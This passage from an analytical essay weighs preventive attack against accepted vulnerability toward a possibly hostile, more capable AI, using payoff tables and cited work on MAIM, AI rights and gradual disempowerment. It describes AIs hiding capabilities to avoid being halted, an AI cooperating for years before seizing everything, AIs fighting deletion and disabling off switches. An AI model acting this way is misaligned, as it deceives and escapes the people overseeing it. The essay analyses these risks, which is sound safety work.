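If the chance of hostility is below one in six, the defender should leave the agent alone even if it could destroy the agent without risk, because the defender would lose too much by destroying it. The size of the benefits also matters. If life with a benign agent were worth +50, accepting the agent would be worth +5 even with a 30 per cent chance of hostility.

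The 84 per cent figure depends on the assumption that even a benign agent would ruin a defender who attacked it and failed. If a failed attack changed nothing, the defender would be left with the same −16 as under acceptance, so any chance of success would make an attack worth trying. Most real opponents react to a failed attack, and some react even to a successful one. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid led Saddam Hussein's government to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

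Defenders also attack the wrong targets. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that no longer existed. Tests for hostility help less than their accuracy suggests if hostile agents are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are hostile and a test correctly classifies 95 per cent of hostile agents and 95 per cent of harmless ones. An agent that the test labels hostile then has only a 16 per cent chance of being hostile (0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0495)), so the defender should still leave it alone.

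Waiting can bring better evidence. Suppose an attack today has a 95 per cent chance of success, which makes it worth −5. If the defender waits a year, it will learn for certain whether the agent is hostile, but an attack's chance of success will fall to 60 per cent. Waiting is worth 0.3 × (−40) + 0.7 × 20 = +2, so the defender should wait. If waiting would reduce the chance of success to below about 37 per cent, the defender should attack now.

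However, the agent may keep the defender from learning anything. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people who can halt an AI while its power is rising. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding is easy enough, every highly capable AI hides its ability, including those that care about people but also want to continue. So a defender who catches an AI hiding its abilities cannot infer that it is hostile. Mohseni advises against halting an AI for its capability alone, because that rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide.

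A hostile agent would also benefit from waiting. In Fearon's and Powell's models, rising states keep the peace while they are weak. But Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that weak, rising states have sometimes gone to war, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War. An opponent may therefore act too soon and give the defender early warning, though it would be foolish to rely on this.

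Even a successful attack may not make the defender safe, because another agent may take the first one's place. If ten agents appear in turn, and each attack has an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the defender has only about a 60 per cent chance of defeating them all.

### Mutual fear and the dark forest

An agent that expects an attack has a reason to attack first. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to.

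*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models people choosing whether to trust an artificial general intelligence or strike it, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. The two stable outcomes are that both sides hold back or both attack. Hypothetical payoffs for the defender illustrate how fear could move the two sides from restraint to attack.

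| | Agent waits | Agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defender waits | 0 | −100 |
| Defender attacks | −20 | −60 |

The defender does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than one in three. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent is hostile, which is too low to justify attacking. But a peaceful agent might also strike out of fear, and the defender puts the chance of that at 20 per cent too. The total chance of being attacked is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36 per cent, so the defender attacks. An agent that can follow this reasoning has even more reason to fear the defender.

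Researchers disagree about how far such a spiral can go. Fearon notes that Powell found no such dynamic between rational opponents. He thinks that if both sides want peace and each only needs to know that the other does too, they could easily settle the question by talking. That is harder if one of them may be a skilled liar. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein expects people and AI systems to have unusual trouble reading each other, because AI abilities are hard to measure, the systems' workings are hard to interpret and the two sides analyse information differently.

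Each of Fearon's gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a duel. Talking does not help them, and repeated dealings cannot enforce a truce because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. In Fearon's model, no peace is stable if the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a side wins 70 per cent of the time when it strikes first and 30 per cent when it strikes second, the advantage is 0.4. Peace can then be stable if the combined costs are 0.5, but not if they are 0.3.

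The novelist Liu Cixin applied similar reasoning to civilisations in space in *The Dark Forest* (2008), comparing them to armed hunters in a wood at night. A civilisation cannot tell whether another is friendly, or whether the other trusts it. A backward civilisation may also advance rapidly without warning. If one civilisation sends a question to another 50 light years away, it must wait a century for the answer, and by then the weaker of the two might have become the stronger. Civilisations in the novel therefore attack any other that reveals its location.

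Critics reply that attacking is dangerous too. If each attack has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the attacker to a third civilisation, a civilisation that attacks 20 times has only a 36 per cent chance of staying hidden. An attack may also miss colonies, whose inhabitants will then know that they have an enemy. Oxygen has marked the Earth's atmosphere as unusual for more than two billion years, yet nobody has sterilised the planet. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because nobody would be alive on a sterilised planet to notice.

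An established power could destroy rivals early at much lower risk. *Echoes of the Invincible* (Smigrodzki, 2013), a mailing list post, imagines an AI that has already spread through space and never changes. Rivals that evolve from microbes must pass through a long series of vulnerable stages, so hitting their planet with an asteroid every few hundred million years would be enough to stop them. The plan works only for an agent that was established before its rivals and can watch every planet where life might start. A defender on one planet, with a rival that may be years or months from overtaking it, has a much harder task.

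### The limits of just-war theory

Traditional defenders of preventive war argued that the balance of power protects everyone's liberty and that a state loses less by fighting early than by fighting late. The philosopher Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that states that accepted this argument would fight countless wars, because power is always shifting. He allowed a state to strike first only if its opponent clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. Fear of a neighbour's growing power is therefore not enough to justify an attack, but he thought Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met the conditions.

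Walzer's test fits armies well because they assemble slowly and in view of others. If an agent could go from harmless to unstoppable in private, waiting would be dangerous long before anyone could show that it meant harm. The philosopher David Luban defends a narrow right of preventive war against rogue states, but rejects a general right because it would let too many states attack one another. His exception depends on a state's record, however, and a new kind of agent may not have one. A defender who claims a wider right also gives the agent an argument for striking first, since the agent can see that its growth alone has made it a legitimate target.

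The scores in the table leave out harm to the agent, which matters if it can suffer or has interests of its own. A defender who attacks when the chance of hostility is 30 per cent has a 70 per cent chance of attacking an innocent agent. If destroying a benign agent counts as a loss of 10, the success rate needed to justify an attack rises from 84 to about 90 per cent. If it counts as a loss of 30, even an attack that is certain to succeed scores −21, which is worse than acceptance.

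Philosophers disagree about whether an AI could have interests, and the numbers are guesses, but even these guesses give a defender a reason to prefer reversible measures. Engineers can stop a program and store a copy, much as rangers might tranquillise and move a bear instead of shooting it. However, somebody might steal the copy and start it again.

### Sabotage as deterrence between states

A state with a vastly more capable AI than its rivals have could endanger them whether or not it controlled the AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their scheme *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM,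 after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this scheme, a state would not try to build a superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was complete.

The mildest measure a state can take against a rival's AI project is espionage. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or hackers quietly disrupt its training, as Stuxnet once disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment. More severe measures are, in order, open cyberattacks on cooling and power supplies, missile strikes on data centres, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states are already vulnerable to such measures, whether they recognise it or not. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during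 construction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to keep themselves vulnerable on purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, and AI powers could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They could also build the data centres far from cities, state in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Each state would threaten destruction while accepting its own vulnerability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend the standoff to buy time for verification and do not expect it to last for decades.

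In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi doubts that states are already in this position. For that, every major power would have to believe that superintelligence is close, that a rival would attack to prevent it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. States have rarely carried out such threats even when the danger was plain, and North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would stop it. A government might fail to notice that a rival is close, or prefer not to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scheme needs attacks limited enough to avoid a general war but damaging enough to matter, and thezvi is not confident that such attacks exist. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months.

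Repeated sabotage could add up, but saboteurs would have to keep up a demanding pace. If each success delays a project by three months, they need four a year to stop its progress, which means five attempts a year if four in five succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that covert sabotage may become infeasible as AI improves surveillance. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

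A leading state could also try to remove the motive for an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage against its adversaries. If the adversaries are very confident that it would gain such an advantage and use it against them, a credible promise may need technical breakthroughs as well as a large policy effort. If they are unsure, which the paper describes as more realistic, a weaker assurance might be enough to keep them from starting a war. In the two-period example, an assurance that raised next year's share from 0.1 to 0.4 would prevent a war worth 1.4.

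### Enforced treaties and the case against private violence

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants states to attack only those who break a common ban. His *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) proposes an international agreement with no exceptions for governments or armies. The signatories would track every advanced chip and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the case for a treaty backed by force. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence aims that are safe for people, so whoever builds one first will kill everyone, including themselves.

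The target would be a data centre, destroyed before the dangerous agent exists. This avoids most of the problems of fighting a superintelligence but still risks a war between states. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) considers what should happen if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats say plainly that other countries are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons if it stays open. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would not let that possibility prevent a strike. He rules out using nuclear weapons against the data centre because an ordinary missile would be enough.

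Yudkowsky wants the threat to be clear because unclear threats have led to wars. According to one account he cites, Hitler mistook Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939 for conciliation. Yudkowsky also rejects the objection that only a world tyranny could enforce a ban. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought the same about nuclear weapons, but states greatly slowed their spread without a world tyranny.

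Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven. The dispute over airstrikes is largely about that thesis. On the scores used above, someone who thinks a superintelligence has a 95 per cent chance of being hostile should attack if the chance of success is above 6 per cent, while someone who puts the chance of hostility at 10 per cent should not attack at all. A state that never signed the treaty can also object that it has harmed nobody, which is Walzer's objection to preventive war. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto it.

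None of this gives private individuals a reason to use violence. Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He condemns such attacks and argues that they could not work, because other people would carry on building AI without Altman and the attack would discredit everyone who wants a ban. A law that applies to every company and country could stop AI development everywhere. People can also see lawful force coming and avoid it, so ideally the state never has to use it.

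Some readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accept that predictable punishment is better than vigilante attacks but deny that states always provide it. One cites Charles I of England, whom Parliament fought because the Crown was breaking its own rules. Another reviewed research on protest and was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protest works and 80 per cent confident that violent protest does not. A third objected that successful violent movements tend to hide their violence afterwards, which would bias the research. But the American and English revolutionaries wanted to replace a particular government, whereas attacking an AI executive leaves the chips, the methods and the rival companies unchanged.

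### Why the chance of success shrinks

Preventive destruction is easiest when the agent is weak, but that is also when there is the least evidence against it. Cutting one cable can disable a program that runs in one building, but a more capable program may be able to copy itself. Suppose a defender has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each copy. With three copies, the chance of destroying them all is about 86 per cent, above the 84 per cent needed to justify an attack when the chance of hostility is 30 per cent. With four copies, it falls to about 81 per cent, and the attack is no longer worth making.

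Threats also become less effective as an AI produces more. Mohseni measures the damage people could do to an AI as a fraction of what it can produce. If people could destroy 10 units of output, an AI that produces 20 would lose half its output, while one that produces 1,000 would lose 1 per cent. In his model, once an AI neither needs people nor cares about them, threats can win people only a share of resources smaller than that fraction. He therefore suggests binding an AI to future terms while people can still halt it, though he notes that the AI might later outthink whoever enforces them.

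A war against a capable AI could also be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare cities or prisoners because both sides have them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* points out that an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so the two sides may not find any restriction that both have an interest in keeping.

People also come to depend on a useful agent. A hospital that hands its records, drug orders and staffing to an AI system can go back to its old methods after a year. After twenty years, few of the staff will know those methods, and switching the system off could kill patients even if it did not resist. People could preserve the option of switching the agent off by requiring essential services to be able to run without it, but they would have to pay for a second system and practise using it.

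## Accepting vulnerability

A weaker party that decides not to attack a stronger agent, perhaps because the attack would probably fail, has to live alongside it. *Accepted vulnerability* means leaving the agent able to do harm and relying on something other than one's own defences to stay safe. For example, a passenger who falls asleep on a train relies on the strangers around her not to rob her, but she would move if she saw one of them going through someone's bag. This differs from the resignation of a prisoner who has given up hope, who relies on nothing and would act the same way whatever he learned about the guards.

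In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will. She distinguishes it from mere reliance because trust requires relying on the other's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food on the shelves can still rely on a security guard to frighten poisoners away, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit. A weaker party can likewise rely on a stronger agent's interests, the law or the agent's fear of retaliation without trusting the agent in Baier's sense.

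Some vulnerability is unavoidable. Baier points out that people need help to look after most of what they value, and that anyone who can look after something can also damage it. An orchard's caretaker, for example, needs keys that would also let him in to harm the trees. In a later essay, *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (Baier, 1997), she adds that accepting vulnerability need not be voluntary. People born after a far more capable agent had taken over running the world would be in its power without having agreed to it.

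Baier thinks trust is reasonable if there are good grounds for expecting good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The second condition is too weak when the agent is unfamiliar and a mistake could be fatal, because someone who knew nothing about the agent would meet it.

### When restraint pays

Suppose the stronger agent gains b in every period in which it cooperates with the weaker party. Alternatively, it can gain g once by seizing everything, after which there is nobody left to cooperate with. Its *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of one unit that it expects to receive next period. The factor is below 1 if the agent is impatient or thinks the arrangement might end. Cooperating for ever is worth

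b + δb + δ²b + … = b/(1 − δ)

so the agent does at least as well by holding back if

b/(1 − δ) ≥ g, or δ ≥ 1 − b/g

| Gain from cooperating each period (b) | Lowest δ at which the agent holds back, if g = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 |
| 0 | none below 1 |

The yearly gain from cooperation, b, may shrink as the agent learns to do without its partner. Suppose b starts at 1 and falls by a tenth each year, while the gain from seizing everything, g, stays at 10 and the discount factor, δ, is 0.95. If the agent puts off the seizure for a year, it gains b but loses 5 per cent of 10, or 0.5. It therefore cooperates for seven years and seizes everything in the eighth, when b has fallen to 0.48. Its motives never change, and seven years of honest dealing would give its partner no warning.

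Patience helps less than the formula suggests. A machine that expected to last for thousands of years might have a discount factor very close to 1, but land and energy keep producing after someone seizes them. If the seized property yields s in every period, then g is s/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes b ≥ s, which doesn't depend on the discount factor. However patient the agent is, it spares its neighbour only if partnership brings it at least as much each period as the seized property would.

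### Comparative advantage

Economists have reason to expect even very unequal parties to gain something from cooperating. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate this with a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is better than Betty at both law and tax preparation, but she still saves $200 by hiring her. Betty has a *comparative advantage* in tax returns because she gives up less by doing them.

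Alice is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it would have to be short of something else to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is better than people at every task. If computer chips limit it, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, because people do not need those chips to live. If energy limits it, people are using up what it needs most, and it gains more by taking over the power stations and letting people starve. When chips are the limit, trade could continue however intelligent the AI became, since there is always another prime to find.

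Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that comparative advantage is no reason to feel safe, because its arithmetic depends on the assumption that everyone's labour continues to exist. Comparative advantage did not stop people from sending horses to glue factories once they had cars, or guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

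A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a machine earns £1,000 an hour, and a person charges £10 for an hour's work that the machine could do in one minute. The machine would lose about £17 in earnings by doing the work itself, so it gains about £7 by hiring the person. But the person's food and housing take up land and energy that the machine could use to earn another £20 an hour. The machine does better by hiring the person than by leaving them idle, as the theory predicts, but it would gain more by getting rid of them and using those resources itself.

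Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for us and lose almost nothing. He compares asking for that gap to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would refuse to give. For trade to save us, people would have to use that sunlight to produce more of what the superintelligence wanted than it could produce with the same light. The small amount does help if the agent cares about people even slightly, since an agent willing to give them a billionth of the Sun's light would be giving them about twice what the Earth receives.

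### Shared law and legal rights

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values*, thinks having a law acceptable to both robots and people matters more than having robots share human values. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's post of the same name, he compares the arrival of vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the country to respect their property. He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. A commenter on Hanson's first post replied that engineers who could make robots obey the law could also give them other values, such as non-violence.

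Hanson hopes that robots will apply to people the same law that keeps the peace among robots. A robot that took a person's house would then weaken the rule that protected its own property. But a law can protect some owners and not others. Australian courts enforced settlers' property rights against one another while treating Aboriginal land as though nobody had owned it, a doctrine the High Court did not reject until 1992. Settlers could therefore take the land without making their own titles less secure.

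Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems legal rights for the sake of human safety. Today the owner of an AI can switch it off or reprogram it, so a capable AI whose goals differ from its owner's has little to lose by fighting. They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

| | People attack | People leave it alone |
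|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A right not to be deleted could give the AI a reason to obey rather than fight, but whether it works depends on the exact numbers. People would still make the AI work for them, but they would have to leave it something. If they gave up 1,500 of their 5,000, the AI would get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight. People would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If people had only 3,999 to start with, they could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep 3,000. They might also withdraw the right later, and the AI would know that.

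Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as a vaccine design for some computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than the 5,000 they could get from a surprise attack.

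This calculation ignores discounting, which can make any number of exchanges insufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more were necessary. An endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ now applies from one exchange to the next. That is only 3,000 if δ is 0.999, and it reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. An agent that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would need about 84 such exchanges a year to reach 5,000.

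Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, because neither party wants to be the only one to hold back. If lasting cooperation is worth 6,000, a party should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If cooperation is worth 10,000, a 17 per cent likelihood is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights could raise these expectations by showing that people mean to cooperate.

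The article cites evidence that commerce encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these cases were human, and neither was vastly more capable than the other. One of the article's footnotes describes a less encouraging case, in which the Portuguese Inquisition picked out rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets, although this badly damaged the country's trade.

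The main objection is that law restrains only parties that need it. Realists in international relations say that states obey international law only when they want to, because no authority stands above them, and a superintelligence might regard human courts the same way. Salib and Goldstein reply that law still influences companies, judges and the police, but this reply covers only the human side of the bargain. They concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. In their view, rights make a difference only for moderately powerful AIs, which can threaten people but still have something to lose.

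Such an AI might use its earnings to become more powerful, so Salib and Goldstein would deny it any right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private. They would also base penalties on how far an offence helped it escape control, even if the offence had not yet harmed anyone, but fines would work only while someone could still collect them.

### Whether care can last

An agent that cared about people for their own sake would have a reason to spare them even when it no longer needed them. But good will is not enough. Baier writes in *Trust* that people who trust someone also believe in that person's competence. Her earlier essay describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. She means well, but nobody asked her to do this. A far more capable agent with equally good intentions might start redesigning cities or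 people.

The agent's care for people also has to survive its growth. An agent that cares about people has a reason to keep caring, much as a parent would refuse a pill that would end their love for their children. A fence has no such safeguard. But the agent might not notice every change, and tsvibt's point that one new idea can alter a whole mind may apply to values too. If every major revision carries the same small risk of destroying the agent's concern for people, that concern will almost certainly be lost eventually, just as a fence with a constant breach rate will almost certainly be breached.

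Some writers argue that machines' care for people would eventually fail even if every machine started with it. They call the process *substrate-needs convergence*. Their argument concerns machinery that learns and makes all its own parts without human help. This machinery must keep replacing worn-out parts, and it also keeps acquiring new programs. Some parts and programs will happen to change their surroundings in ways that help produce more of the same, so they will spread, whether or not anything intended it. Machines also need different conditions from people. Making chips, for example, involves melting silicon at about 1,400°C. The writers conclude that, over a long enough time, the machinery would reshape the planet to fit the conditions it needs, and people would die.

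Machines that cared about people could try to prevent this by detecting and correcting harmful effects. Supporters of the argument think the machines would fail, because evolution can act on all of the machinery's physical effects, while the machinery can control only those it can measure and predict. But as with other arguments that draw on Ashby's law, a few general precautions might be enough to prevent the fatal effects.

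One critic thinks whether accepting vulnerability succeeds would depend on the particular minds and the world they live in. Most Hindus in India do not eat cows, though they easily could, so a more intelligent species can collectively decide not to exploit a weaker one. A civilisation of machines might have a similar taboo, protected by many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Supporters of the argument being criticised reply that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old and that people and cows need much the same environment. They add that backup safeguards work well in aircraft, whose designers know what has to be kept safe, but not in machinery that keeps changing how it works. They also say that almost every machine would have to observe the taboo.

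A simple calculation casts doubt on that last claim. Suppose one machine in a million ignores the taboo, and machines like it multiply 10 per cent faster each year than the rest. If nobody stops them, they will make up half the population after about 145 years. But if the other machines find and dismantle a tenth of them each year, their numbers relative to the rest fall by 1 per cent a year (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and they slowly disappear. Restraint therefore need not be universal, provided that the policing never weakens, which is a demanding condition because the machines doing the policing would be evolving too.

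### The chance of meeting someone stronger

An agent with no concern for the weak might still treat them well in case it later meets someone stronger. Imagine a series of civilisations, each of which discovers a weaker one and expects a stronger one to discover it. A civilisation gets 3 points if it exploits its weaker neighbour and 2 if it treats it well, while the neighbour gets 0 if exploited and 2 if treated well. Suppose every civilisation treats others at least as well as those others treated anyone weaker. A civilisation that exploits its neighbour gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 when the stronger civilisation arrives.

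Kindness is the better choice only if that punishment is at least 50 per cent likely. A stronger civilisation would have to turn up, find out what happened and follow the rule. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all three is 51 per cent, which is barely enough. If one of them drops to 70 per cent, the chance of all three falls to 45 per cent and exploitation becomes the better choice.

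Universal selfishness is also stable, because an agent gains nothing from being kind if nobody else follows the rule. An agent that was sure nobody stronger existed could ignore the rule. The rule also doesn't define "weaker neighbour". If the term includes animals, people who hoped to benefit from the rule might have to justify how they treat chickens.

### The power to retaliate

The weaker party may be able to make a seizure costly. If the stronger agent would suffer retaliation costing R with probability r, the seizure is worth only g − rR, and the agent holds back if

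δ ≥ 1 − b/(g − rR)

With b = 1 and g = 10, a 50% chance of losing 10 lowers the required discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8. If the agent gains nothing from cooperating (b = 0), only the threat can deter it, so the expected loss rR must be at least g.

Nuclear deterrence shows that a weaker state can protect itself this way. France built its nuclear force during the Cold War on the idea that it could deter the Soviet Union without matching it, as long as it could do more damage than conquering France was worth. But some of the weapons had to survive a surprise attack, so nuclear powers hide them in submarines. If an enemy has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of a state's four submarines at sea, the chance that at least one survives is 34 per cent. If the enemy's chance rises to 99 per cent, the chance that one survives falls to 4 per cent. A far more capable agent might find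 a new way to detect all four.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could deter an AI with a *dead hand*, an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after a takeover. They think this would harm an AI far more than it harmed people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. They also note that an off switch would be some deterrent even if it worked only some of the time. But the agent would have a strong reason to disable such systems first, and triggering them would do people more harm as hospitals and farms came to depend on AI.

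An automatic threat can also go off by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm, a human check that a dead hand would not have.

### The costs of depending on a stronger agent

Vulnerability may be bad for the weaker party even if the stronger agent never harms anyone. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that freedom means not living under another's arbitrary power, so a slave is unfree even if a kind master never interferes. The slave can act only as long as the master allows it, and has good reason to watch his moods and flatter him. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere reduces the slave's freedom very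 little.

The disagreement affects what a weaker party should want. Pettit's critics hold that people would lose little freedom under a superintelligence that was reliably benevolent and left them alone. For Pettit, improving its motives would not make them free. They would need some way to challenge its decisions and make it comply, which is difficult when it is much more capable than they are.

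People could also lose their influence without any agent setting out to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. The more of this work AI can do, the less reason these institutions have to respond to what people want. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

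The losses can reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers does not have to fear a strike, and it can spend its profits lobbying for laws that suit it. Those laws may make it even easier to replace people. In the repeated-game condition, b shrinks towards zero without anyone having to seize anything, and every AI system involved might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

### Limiting the damage

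People who accept vulnerability can still reduce how much they stand to lose, even if they don't foresee what will cause the loss. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway keeps duplicates of seeds from collections around the world. After the Syrian civil war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew some of the duplicates they had stored there in 2015 and grew new stock in Lebanon and Morocco.

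Spreading things out can also make theft less tempting. Suppose an orchard's owner divides apples worth 10 equally among ten barns. A thief who also profits from trading with the owner can rob only one barn before the trade stops, so the value of seizure, g, falls from 10 to 1. If the trade is worth 1 a year to the thief, he does at least as well by trading, however impatient he is. But if he can rob all ten barns at once, g is still 10.

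Reserves have to last as long as the recovery takes. Six months of food will not save a town that needs 18 months to restart its farms without the machines that used to run them. Skills matter too, because people who can still grow food and treat the sick by older methods have more to bargain with and are harder to push aside.

These measures work best against accidents, limited attacks and agents that are indifferent to people. They do little against an agent that is searching for survivors or wants the whole planet for itself. They can also create new risks, since each extra copy of a secret is another that can be stolen. Some losses are permanent whatever people have stored, such as the deaths of patients while a hospital restores its records from a backup.
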